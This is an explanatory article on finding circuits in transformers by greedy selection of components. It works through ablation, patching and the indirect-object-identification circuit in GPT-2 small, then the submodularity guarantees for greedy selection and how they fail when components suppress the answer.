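# Greedy selection of model components: when submodularity guarantees a good choice, and when it does not

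## What does it mean to select components that explain a behaviour?

Greedy selection of model components is a way of explaining what a neural network does. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and looks for a small set of the network's parts that accounts for it. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so the researcher either builds the set one part at a time, always adding the part that helps most, or starts with the whole network and removes parts. This method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of networks, not only their inputs and outputs.

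A 1978 theorem guarantees that choosing parts greedily achieves at least about 63% of the best score possible for a set of the same size, provided that adding a part never lowers the score and that each part helps less as the set grows. Either condition can fail in a network whose parts feed into one another.

### Components and circuits

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared channel that every part of the network reads from and adds its output to. At any layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier parts.

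An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. The other main part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes them through a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Each number in the longer list is a neuron. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also work with features, which are patterns across many neurons that each correspond to one concept. An edge connects one part's output to the input of a later part.

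"Component" here means any part of the model that an experimenter can switch off or replace on its own, which includes all of these. A circuit is a subset of the components, with their connections, that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The size of the search depends a good deal on how finely the model is divided. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, but Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts roughly 32,000 edges between them.

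### Ablation and patching

Experimenters test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means running the network with that component's output replaced by something uninformative. Zero is the obvious replacement but not a very good one, because later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as if it were a constant. Mean ablation therefore uses the component's average output over some set of inputs. A third option is to use the component's output on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers this option, arguing that zeros and means can push the network into states that never occur in normal use.

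When the different input is a deliberate contrast, the technique is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If zeroing out a component spoils the answer, the component might handle the landmark or it might handle English. If the experimenter instead pastes in the component's output from "The Louvre is in", what the two prompts share stays the same, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" suggests that the component handles the landmark. Path patching does the same for a single edge, replacing only what travels along that connection.

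What a patch shows depends on its direction. Pasting activations from the contrasting prompt into a normal run ("noising") shows what the behaviour needs. Pasting normal activations into a run on the contrasting prompt ("denoising") shows what is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into the answer. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", even though the neuron needs the head to produce it, because the neuron's stored activation was computed using the head's output. A stricter test of whether a set of components is enough by itself is therefore to ablate everything outside the set, so that each remaining component has to compute with what the others in the set supply.

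### The running example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject.

The score is the logit difference. A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a number, the logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is positive when the model gives the right name the higher probability. Over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. Heimersheim and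 Nanda also favour this metric, because it cancels out the effect of components that only make names in general more likely, and because contributions to the residual stream add up almost linearly in it.

The network has twelve layers of twelve heads. Heads are usually labelled by layer and position, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that produce most of the behaviour and sorted them into seven classes.

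| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the output of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from the subject |
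| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names too, but push their logits down |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until someone ablates the name movers, then take over much of their work |

Two of these classes, the negative name movers and the backup heads, complicate selection. Patching a negative name mover's direct path to the output raises the score. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. Why the network has either class is not settled, though Wang and colleagues offer two guesses. The negative heads may limit the penalty for wrong predictions, and the backups may result from dropout, a training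 method that disables random parts of the network.

Their ablations replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that use the same template but contain three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name repeats. They left the MLPs intact. Ablating every MLP after the first layer destroys the behaviour, so a circuit of heads found this way explains the task only if the MLPs are assumed.

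### Selection as a problem about sets

Let V be the ground set, which contains all n components that can be selected. If the components are the attention heads of GPT-2 small, n = 144. A set function f assigns a number f(S) to every subset S of V. Once the experimenter has fixed the prompts, the metric and the kind of ablation, each subset S defines an experiment, and f(S) is its result.

Let F(S) be the average logit difference when the heads in S run normally and all the others are ablated, so F(V) = 3.56. We can define two set functions from F.

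- The sufficiency score, F(S) − F(∅), measures how much of the behaviour remains when only S is left intact.
- The damage score, F(V) − F(V∖S), measures how much of the behaviour disappears when S is ablated and the rest is left intact.

Subtracting F(∅) only makes the empty set score zero. Wang and colleagues report that F for the 26-head circuit is 0.46 below its value for the full model, so the circuit retains 87% of the logit difference. This closeness to the full model is the circuit's faithfulness. Other metrics can replace the logit difference. Khadka compares the whole next-token distribution with the intact model's and scales the result so that the full network scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0.

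"Find the components that explain the behaviour" can now mean either of two problems:

- *Budget problem:* among all sets of at most k components, find the one with the largest f(S).
- *Threshold problem:* among all sets with f(S) ≥ τ, find the one with the fewest components.

Solving the budget problem for every k would also solve the threshold problem, because the smallest k whose best set reaches τ gives the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend considering the whole curve of performance recovered against number of components. They find recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

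Selecting components is difficult because there are so many possible sets. With 144 heads there are 2^144 subsets, about 2 × 10^43. Limiting the selection to ten heads still leaves about 770 trillion subsets, which would take over 24,000 years to evaluate at a thousand per second. With 32,000 edges, the number of subsets has more than 9,600 digits.

Exhaustive search works on small pools. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) goes up to fourteen heads and 16,384 combinations, each tested on 2,048 pairs of prompts. But the pool has to be chosen first, and the fourteen-head study chose the heads with the largest individual effects. This would miss a head that has little effect alone but a large effect in combination with others. The study partly guards against this by also testing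 all 10,296 pairs among the full set of 144 heads. Testing every pair is feasible, but there are nearly half a million triples.

### How contributions combine

Any faster method has to assume something about how the value of a set depends on its members. The basic quantity is the marginal gain of a component e with respect to a set S that does not contain it:

f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S)

This is what e adds once S is in place. A set function is *monotone* if no marginal gain is ever negative. It is *submodular* if the marginal gain of a component never rises as the set it joins grows. In symbols, for every S ⊆ T and every e outside T,

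f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T).

A function is *supermodular* if the inequality is reversed, so that a component's marginal gain never falls as the set grows. A function that is both submodular and supermodular is *modular*. Each component then has a fixed value, and if f(∅) = 0, the value of a set is the sum of its members' values. The following invented numbers for two heads, a and b, show the possibilities.

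| Type of function | f({a}) | f({b}) | f({a, b}) | Gain of b alone | Gain of b after a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, monotone | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Submodular, monotone | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Supermodular, monotone | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Modular, not monotone | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Submodular, not monotone | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The last two rows show that whether gains shrink is independent of whether they stay above zero. For example, a function can be modular even if one head always lowers its value by the same amount.

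With more than two components, the definitions become very demanding because they must hold for every component and every pair of nested sets. A function is not submodular if even one pair of heads reinforce each other in one context. If some other pair overlaps, the function is not supermodular either, and most possible functions are neither. Checking either property by enumeration over the full set of heads is infeasible, because there are 10,296 pairs and each must be checked with 2^142 possible sets of other heads.

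When people rank components by individual importance, they assume modularity, often without noticing. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this assumption to a well-known formal account of faithfulness, in which removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. They add that this frequently fails in neural networks.

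Whether the function is submodular also depends on which score the experimenter picks. Suppose that either of two heads is enough for the behaviour, which is worth 1 point. On the sufficiency score, each head alone earns 1 and the pair also earns 1, which is submodular. On the damage score for the same network, ablating either head alone does no damage and ablating both does 1 point of damage, which is supermodular. If the behaviour needs both heads, the sufficiency score is supermodular and the damage score is submodular. The scale of measurement can also change the result. Suppose that two heads each add exactly 2 to the logit difference, regardless of which other components are active. Measured in logits, their effect is modular. Measured as the probability of "Mary" as against "John", it depends on the starting logit difference. From 0, the first head adds 38 percentage points and the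 second adds only 10, which is submodular. From −4, the first adds 10 and the second adds 38, which is supermodular.

### Three simple procedures

*Top-k selection* scores each component alone and keeps the k highest. This takes n evaluations (144 for the heads), each of which runs the network over the whole set of prompts. If f is modular, the result is the best set of size k. For edges, researchers often avoid running a separate evaluation for each one by using edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. Barez and colleagues note that the simplest way to build a circuit from those estimates is to keep the highest-scoring edges.

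*Forward greedy* starts with the empty set. At each step it computes the marginal gain of every remaining component and adds the one with the largest gain, stopping when it has k components or the score reaches τ. Unlike top-k selection, it takes account of what the set already contains. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes this procedure for attention heads, with a budget k and a pool screened beforehand. Choosing 26 of 144 heads takes 3,419 evaluations. Wang and colleagues used a randomised version that needs fewer evaluations because it compares only five or ten candidates per step. They used it for a different purpose, to find sets of heads whose removal would make their circuit and the full model behave differently.

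*Backward elimination* starts with every component in place and repeatedly removes one whose loss is tolerable. Going from 144 heads down to 26 would take 10,089 evaluations if every remaining head were re-tested before each removal, and the same approach is impractical for tens of thousands of edges. The best-known automated method, ACDC (short for automatic circuit discovery), therefore considers each edge only once. Working backwards from the output, it patches each edge and permanently deletes it if the metric moves by less than a preset threshold. Barez and colleagues list among its limitations that the remaining circuit can depend on the threshold and on the order in which the algorithm visits the edges.

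## Why does greedy selection work when returns diminish?

Forward greedy selection never removes a component, even if later additions make it redundant, so there is no obvious reason why the final set should be close to the best one. In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that, for any monotone submodular set function, greedy selection achieves at least about 63% of the best value possible for a set of the same size. The theorem comes from operations research, where the things to choose might be sites for warehouses.

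### Heads that cover prompts

Suppose a researcher tests three heads on six prompts. A head "covers" a prompt if the model answers it correctly with the other two heads ablated. For any set S of these heads, let f(S) be the number of prompts the model answers correctly when the heads outside S are ablated. Suppose also that the model answers a prompt correctly in this setting exactly when at least one head in S covers it.

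| Head | Prompts it covers | f of the head alone |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| Z | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

This f is monotone because adding a head never uncovers a prompt. It is also submodular because a head's marginal gain is the number of its prompts that the set does not yet cover, and that number never increases as the set grows.

With a budget of two heads, greedy selection starts with Z, which covers four prompts. X would then add only prompt 1 and Y would add only prompt 6, so greedy selection takes either one and ends with five prompts covered. The best pair is X and Y, which together cover all six. Greedy selection misses this pair because it starts with Z, which has the highest individual score but isn't in the best pair. It still reaches 5/6 of the best value, or about 83%.

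### The theorem

Let f be monotone and submodular with f(∅) = 0, let O be a set of k components with the highest possible value, and let S_k be the set that forward greedy has built after k steps. Then

f(S_k) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] · f(O).

| Budget k | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.651 |
| 26 | 0.639 |
| k → ∞ | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 |

The formula does not include n, the total number of components, so the guarantee is the same for choosing ten out of 144 heads as for choosing ten out of 32,000 edges.

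Because the guarantee requires f(∅) = 0, it applies to the improvement over the fully ablated model. If ablating every head leaves a logit difference of 0.5, greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible increase above 0.5, not 63% of the best logit difference.

A 63% guarantee is rather weak for explaining a behaviour. If the best 26 heads recovered 87% of the behaviour, the theorem would guarantee only that the 26 heads chosen greedily recover about 56%. This is the worst case, though, and greedy selection may do much better on a particular network.

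### The proof

Let S_i be the set after i greedy steps, and let o_1, …, o_k be the members of O. We compare how far the value of S_i is from the best value with how much the next greedy step gains.

1. *Monotonicity.* f(O) ≤ f(S_i ∪ O). Joining greedy's current set to the best set cannot make it worse.
2. *No assumption.* f(S_i ∪ O) equals f(S_i) plus the gains from adding o_1, then o_2, and so on up to o_k, each on top of the ones before it. This is true of any set function.
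3. *Submodularity.* The gain of o_j on top of S_i and o_1, …, o_(j−1) is at most its gain on top of S_i alone. The joint gain of the whole set O is therefore at most the sum of the individual gains f(S_i ∪ {o_j}) − f(S_i).
4. *The greedy choice.* None of these k individual gains is larger than f(S_(i+1)) − f(S_i), because greedy considered every remaining component and took the one with the largest gain. (If some o_j is already in S_i, its gain is zero, and greedy's gain is never below zero.)

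Putting the four lines together gives

f(O) − f(S_i) ≤ k · [f(S_(i+1)) − f(S_i)].

The left side is the gap between greedy's current value and the best value. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization* explains that each addition removes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of it is left after each step. Since f(∅) = 0, the gap starts at f(O), and after k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k · f(O), which is the theorem. The limit follows because (1 − 1/k)^k rises towards 1/e, about 0.368, as k grows.

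We can check this argument on the three heads. The best value is 6 and k = 2, so the first step must gain at least 3, and choosing Z gains 4. The remaining gap is 2, so the second step must gain at least 1, and it gains exactly 1.

The formula gives the best possible guarantee for greedy, because for every k there are functions on which greedy does no better. An example for k = 2 has eight prompts, with head X covering prompts 1 to 4, Y covering 5 to 8 and Z covering 3 to 6. X and Y together cover all eight, but each head alone covers four, so greedy may pick Z first. Z shares two prompts with X and two with Y, so either one can then add only two more. Greedy ends with six of the eight prompts, which is exactly the 75% that the formula gives for k = 2.

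The proof also covers greedy runs longer than k steps. After ℓ steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^ℓ · f(O), where O is still the best set of size k. A greedy set of 26 heads is therefore guaranteed at least 93.5% of the value of the best ten heads. To guarantee 90% of the value of the best 26 heads, greedy selection would need to pick 59. A researcher who can accept a circuit two or three times larger than necessary gets a much better guarantee than 63%.

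The guarantee also does not require exact comparisons between candidates. Experimenters often estimate gains from gradients or a small sample of prompts, so they may pick a component that is slightly worse than the best available. If every pick has at least a fraction α of the largest available gain, the same argument gives a guarantee of 1 − e^(−α), which is 55% for α = 0.8. Relaxing step 3 similarly, with a number γ that measures how far f is from being submodular, gives a guarantee for scores that are only roughly submodular.

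### Why top-k selection does worse

Top-k selection ignores overlap between heads. If we add a fourth head, W, that covers the same prompts as Z (2, 3, 4 and 5), then Z and W have the two highest individual scores, so top-2 selection takes both and covers four prompts. Greedy selection also takes Z first, but W would then add no new prompts, so it takes X or Y next and covers five.

The difference grows with the budget. Suppose ten identical heads all cover the same 100 prompts, and nine other heads cover 99 prompts each, with no overlap. Top-10 selection takes the ten identical heads and covers 100 prompts. Greedy takes one of them, then the nine others, and covers 991.

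If f is monotone and submodular with f(∅) = 0, top-k selection, which picks the k components with the highest individual values, gets at least 1/k of the best possible value. The best set of k components is worth at most the sum of its members' individual values, and so at most k times the best single component, which top-k selection always includes. With ten components, this guarantees 10% of the best value, compared with 65% for greedy selection.

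Duplicates are plausible in real networks. For example, the IOI circuit has name movers and backups for them. If researchers estimate each edge's effect separately and keep the edges with the highest estimates, the only general guarantee is therefore 1/k, even if the score is monotone and submodular.

### Why no efficient method can guarantee more

One could hope that a cleverer algorithm would beat 63%. Two results rule this out, for two different kinds of algorithm.

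In the first kind, the algorithm can learn about f only by evaluating it on sets of its choice, as in ablation experiments. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied a family of methods that extend greedy. For a chosen number q, the method tries every possible starting set of q components, completes each of them greedily and keeps the best result. The amount of computation grows like n^(q+1), and the guaranteed share of the best value is

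1 − ((k − q)/k) · ((k − q − 1)/(k − q))^(k−q).

With q = 0 this is plain greedy. For choosing ten heads out of 144, the formula gives the following figures.

| Heads chosen exhaustively (q) | Evaluations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,395 | 65.1% |
| 1 | about 180,000 | 68.8% |
| 2 | about 11.4 million | 72.5% |

Eight thousand times as much computation raises the guarantee by about seven percentage points. Nemhauser and Wolsey's main result is that no algorithm limited to the order of n^(q+1) computations can guarantee more. For any fixed q, the guarantee also falls back towards 1 − 1/e as k grows.

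Intuitively, results of this kind hold because a valuable set can be very hard to find. One can construct a monotone submodular function whose value on nearly every set depends only on the set's size. The exceptions are sets that overlap unusually heavily with one secret set. An algorithm that evaluates relatively few sets will probably never evaluate an exception, so its evaluations provide no information about where the secret set is.

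A researcher may know more than this. In the prompt example, a table of which head covers which prompt lets her calculate f for any set without running the model again. Choosing a fixed number of heads to cover the most prompts is then the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of 1 − 1/e + ε of the best coverage for any ε above zero, even with the full table. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed proof of "yes". Most computer scientists believe the two are different.

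Feige's proof turns a logical formula into a coverage problem. In a simplified version, with heads and prompts in place of his subsets and points, each head covers a fraction 1/k of the prompts and belongs to a group of k heads that divide all the prompts among themselves. If some assignment of true and false makes the formula true, then some k heads cover every prompt without overlap. If no assignment does, the available choices overlap as though the heads were picked at random from different groups. Each new head then covers only 1/k of the prompts still uncovered, so k heads miss a fraction (1 − 1/k)^k of the prompts, the same expression as in the greedy theorem. An efficient algorithm that always achieved noticeably more than 63% of the best coverage could distinguish the two cases, which computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do.

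Both results are about the worst case, so on a given network another method can still beat greedy, or greedy can find the best set. But they imply that any better general guarantee for an efficient method needs assumptions beyond monotonicity and submodularity.

### The smallest set that reaches a threshold

Circuit discovery usually resembles the threshold problem more than the budget problem, so forward greedy adds components until f(S) reaches τ instead of stopping at k components.

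Wolsey (1982), in *An analysis of the greedy algorithm for the submodular set covering problem*, worked out how large the resulting set can be. His cleanest result is for monotone submodular functions that take only whole-number values, such as a count of prompts. In that case, as Young, in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*, states it, greedy uses at most H_d times as many components as the smallest set that would do, where d is the largest gain of any single component and

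H_d = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d ≤ 1 + ln d.

The theorem is about reaching the maximum value of f. To reach a lower threshold τ instead, one can replace f(S) with min(f(S), τ), which is still monotone and submodular. The theorem also allows components to be assigned different sizes, provided that greedy picks the largest gain per unit of size. A researcher could use this to count a whole MLP layer as larger than one attention head.

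In the six-prompt example with τ = 6, greedy selection takes three heads (Z, X and Y), although two are enough. The largest single gain is 4 and H_4 is about 2.08, so by the theorem, greedy selection takes at most four heads.

The ratio can grow with the number of prompts. Suppose there are 2,046 prompts, and heads X and Y cover half of them each. Ten more heads cover 1,024, 512, 256 and so on down to 2 prompts, without overlapping one another, and each draws equally on X's half and Y's half. Greedy first picks the head that covers 1,024 prompts, because X and Y cover only 1,023 each. X and Y then have 511 uncovered prompts each, while the next head has 512, and the next head keeps this one-prompt lead at every later step. Greedy ends up with ten heads when two would have covered everything. H_1024 is about 7.5, so the theorem's limit here is 15 heads.

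A logarithmic factor is also about the best any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. Feige proved that no such algorithm can always get within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the smallest cover, where n is now the number of prompts. The proof assumes that some NP problems can't be solved deterministically in n^(O(log log n)) time. This is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because that running time is only a little more than polynomial.

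Most scores for circuits are not whole numbers. Logit differences and probabilities vary continuously, and algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey's generalization* describes Wolsey's bounds for such functions as weaker and not fully satisfying. One of them follows from the proof given earlier. Let m be the size of the smallest set that reaches τ. Each greedy step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap to τ, so after i steps the gap is at most τ · e^(−i/m). If greedy stops after T steps, and the gap just before the last step was δ, then

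T ≤ 1 + m · ln(τ/δ).

The bound becomes large when δ is tiny, which happens if greedy gets just short of the threshold and needs one more component to cross it. Accepting a small shortfall avoids this problem. Greedy reaches 99% of τ in at most m · ln 100 steps, or about 4.6 times the size of the smallest set that reaches τ.

The bound can also show that no very small circuit exists. Suppose that the score is monotone and submodular, the threshold τ is 3 logits, and greedy selection reaches 2.95 with 25 heads and crosses τ with the 26th. Then the shortfall after 25 heads is δ = 0.05, and ln(3/0.05) is about 4.09. The bound gives 25 ≤ 4.09 · m, where m is the size of the smallest set that reaches the threshold, so that set has at least seven heads.

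All of these guarantees are for forward greedy. They do not cover backward elimination, so they do not cover ACDC.

### A better bound once the run is over

The figure of 63% holds for every monotone submodular function, including ones designed to mislead greedy. Once a researcher has an actual set in hand, she can usually prove something stronger about it. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof did not depend on how S_i came about, so for any set S at all,

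f(O) ≤ f(S) + the sum of the k largest marginal gains with respect to S.

*Outbreak Detection in Networks*, Stanford SNAP's course notes on placing sensors in a network, calls this a data-dependent bound. Computing it takes one additional evaluation for each component outside S, or 118 evaluations when S contains 26 of 144 heads. The bound also applies when S is a circuit that someone found by hand.

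In the six-prompt example, greedy selection picks Z and X, which together have value 5. The only other head, Y, would add 1, so no pair can be worth more than 6. The researcher can therefore know, without testing any other pair, that greedy selection reached at least 5/6 of the best value. In a larger invented case, suppose 26 heads reach a score of 3.0 and no other head would add more than 0.01. The best set of 26 is then worth at most 3.0 + 26 × 0.01 = 3.26, so the chosen set has at least 92% of the best value, compared with the 64% guaranteed in advance.

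Greedy computes these gains at every step anyway, so each intermediate set gives an upper bound on f(O), and the lowest of these bounds also holds. Before the first step, the bound is the sum of the k highest individual scores, which is 4 + 3 = 7 in the example. After greedy picks Z, the bound is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

This argument fails without submodularity. If two heads have an effect only when both are present, each has a marginal gain of zero while the other is missing, and the formula would wrongly imply that there was nothing left to find. Small gains from all the remaining heads are evidence that a circuit is nearly the best of its size, but only if there is separate reason to believe that the score is submodular.

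### Lazy evaluation

Plain greedy needs 3,419 evaluations to choose 26 of 144 heads, and most of them only confirm that a poor candidate is still poor. Lazy greedy avoids many of these evaluations by keeping the components sorted by their most recently measured gains. When f is submodular, a component's current gain cannot exceed the gain measured earlier on a smaller set.

Suppose that in the first round head a gains 1.2, b gains 0.9, c gains 0.5 and all the others gain less. Greedy adds a. At the next step the lazy version re-tests only b, which is now first in the list, and its gain has fallen to 0.7. The other heads gained at most 0.5 before and cannot gain more now, so b must be the best choice, and this step has needed one evaluation instead of 143. If b's gain had fallen to 0.4, b would have dropped below c in the list, and the lazy version would have re-tested c next.

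Apart from ties, lazy evaluation chooses the same set as plain greedy, so all the guarantees carry over. According to Stanford SNAP's notes, it takes as long as plain greedy in the worst case but is much faster on average. The six-prompt example is one of the bad cases. After Z is chosen, the gain of X falls from 3 to 1, which is below Y's old gain, so the algorithm has to re-test both.

The lazy version needs fewer evaluations, but it does not always finish sooner. According to *Lazy Greedy*, from the documentation of apricot, a software library for submodular selection, maintaining the list can take a lot of computation, and the method is hard to run in parallel or on a GPU. Plain greedy's 143 tests in the second round are independent, so a laboratory with enough hardware can run them all at once. The lazy version has to run its tests one at a time, because each result determines whether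 another test is needed.

Lazy evaluation also goes wrong if a gain can rise. Suppose c works well only with a, so its gain increases from 0.5 to 0.8 once a is in the set. Plain greedy would re-test c and take it. Lazy greedy re-tests b, finds a gain of 0.7, compares it with c's outdated 0.5 and takes b. The researcher cannot detect this error from lazy greedy's output. With plain greedy, the researcher can compare each component's gains from one step to the next, and if the gains are computed exactly, a single increase proves that the score is not submodular.

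## What goes wrong when adding a component can hurt?

Without monotonicity, greedy selection can end up with an arbitrarily small share of the best value, even if the score is submodular. Suppose a network has 100 ordinary components and one special component, v. A set without v scores one point per component, and a set with v always scores 2. Greedy selection picks v first, because v alone scores 2 and any other component alone scores 1. Nothing it adds afterwards changes the score, although the 100 ordinary components together would score 100. An ordinary component adds 1 to a set without v and 0 to a set with v, while v adds 2 − s to a set of s ordinary components. No component's gain increases as the set grows, so the score is submodular. It is not monotone, because adding v to three or more ordinary components lowers the score.

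Forward greedy takes v first, because v alone scores 2 and any other component alone scores 1. Adding more components then leaves the score at 2. The best set of ten components excludes v and scores 10, so greedy reaches 20% of the best value. With a budget of 100 components, it reaches 2%.

The proof of the 63% guarantee fails at its first line, f(O) ≤ f(S_i ∪ O). If O is the ten ordinary components and S_1 is {v}, the left side is 10 and the right side is 2. The other three lines still hold. Adding components to {v} does not improve it, but without the first line we cannot conclude anything about O from this. The bound that a researcher can compute after a run fails for the same reason. Here it equals 2 plus ten gains of zero, so she would wrongly conclude that greedy had found the best set.

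Backward elimination does better in this example because removing v from the full network raises the score from 2 to 100. However, it can get stuck when pairs of components cancel each other out.

Greedy loses little if the score is nearly monotone. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (Mualem and Feldman, 2022) defines the monotonicity ratio m of a non-negative score as the smallest value of f(T)/f(S) over all pairs of sets with S ⊆ T. A ratio of 1 means the score is monotone, and a ratio of 0.9 means adding components never destroys more than 10% of a set's value. The first line of the proof then becomes m · f(O) ≤ f(S_i ∪ O), which guarantees greedy at least m(1 − 1/e) of f(O), or 57% for m = 0.9. In the example with v, m is only 0.02. Mualem and Feldman say computing m for a given function seems difficult, so a researcher would have to derive a bound on it from what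 she knows about her score.

### Components that suppress the answer

Two heads in the IOI circuit, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what 10.7 does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

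McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of text completions that the head affected most and found that 80% of the sample fitted this description. They also designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. It preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across a large collection of web text.

On ordinary text, the head improves the model's predictions. But in IOI the right answer is a name that has already appeared, so the same behaviour lowers the score. Whether a component has a negative marginal gain therefore depends on the task and the metric as well as the component.

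Suppression of this kind is compatible with diminishing returns. Suppose two name movers add 2 each to the logit difference, and a suppressing head removes a quarter of whatever they add. The suppressing head changes the score by 0 on its own, by −0.5 alongside one name mover and by −1 alongside both. A name mover's gain falls from 2 to 1.5 once the suppressing head is in the set. No component's gain rises as the set grows, so the score is submodular. *Tight Bounds for Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization under a Cardinality Constraint* (Aggarwal, 2026) introduces the problem with a standard example from graph theory that has the same structure. The total weight of the arrows leading out of a set of points is submodular, but adding a point that one of these arrows leads to removes that arrow's weight from the total.

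There is evidence that the real negative heads depend on the name movers in roughly this way. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the two negative heads had less to suppress, and they accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

Greedy goes wrong with components like v, which help when added to a small set and hurt when added to a large one. Heads that only suppress are easier to handle. If the score is submodular and f(∅) = 0, a component that scores zero or less on its own has a gain of zero or less in every set. Neither greedy nor the best set has to include it, so we can delete it from the ground set in advance. If the score is monotone on the remaining components, the 63% guarantee holds in full.

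A circuit that leaves out the suppressing heads no longer describes what the model does. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods that miss negative components will not give faithful explanations. Forward greedy selection on the logit difference has this problem if it stops when no remaining gain is positive.

### Scores that penalise overshoot

A circuit without the suppressing heads can also have a larger logit difference than the full model. If faithfulness means closeness to the full model, this excess should lower the circuit's score. Let x be the fraction of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, so that x = 1 is a perfect match. The simple score 1 − |1 − x| penalises deviations in either direction.

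Suppose that each head contributes 0.6 to x.

| Heads in the circuit | x | Score | Gain of the last head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The third head hurts because the circuit already overshoots, but the gains keep falling. This holds for any score of this shape when all the effects have the same sign. The score is a concave function of x, so its slope never increases as x grows. If all effects are positive, a larger set has a larger x, where adding the same amount gains no more. If all effects are negative, a larger set has a smaller x, where the slope is at least as large, so subtracting the same amount loses at least as much. The score is submodular in both cases.

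This argument fails when some effects are positive and others are negative. For example, a suppressing head might have an effect of −0.2. Adding it to one ordinary head moves x from 0.6 to 0.4 and lowers the score by 0.2 points. Adding it to two moves x from 1.2 to 1.0 and raises the score by 0.2 points. The head's gain is larger when it is added to the larger set, so the score is not submodular.

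This failure can occur without the overshoot penalty, for example with the saturating score min(x, 1), which gives the maximum score of 1 to any circuit that recovers at least the whole behaviour. Suppose heads a and b each have an effect of +1 and head c has an effect of −1.

| Set before adding b | Score before | Score after | Gain of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 1 | 1 |

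Head b is redundant when only a is present, but it becomes useful once c has cancelled a. A network with both name movers and negative name movers has effects of both signs, so a saturating score applied to it may not be submodular. The guarantees for non-monotone scores do not solve this problem, because they all still require diminishing returns.

### A price per component

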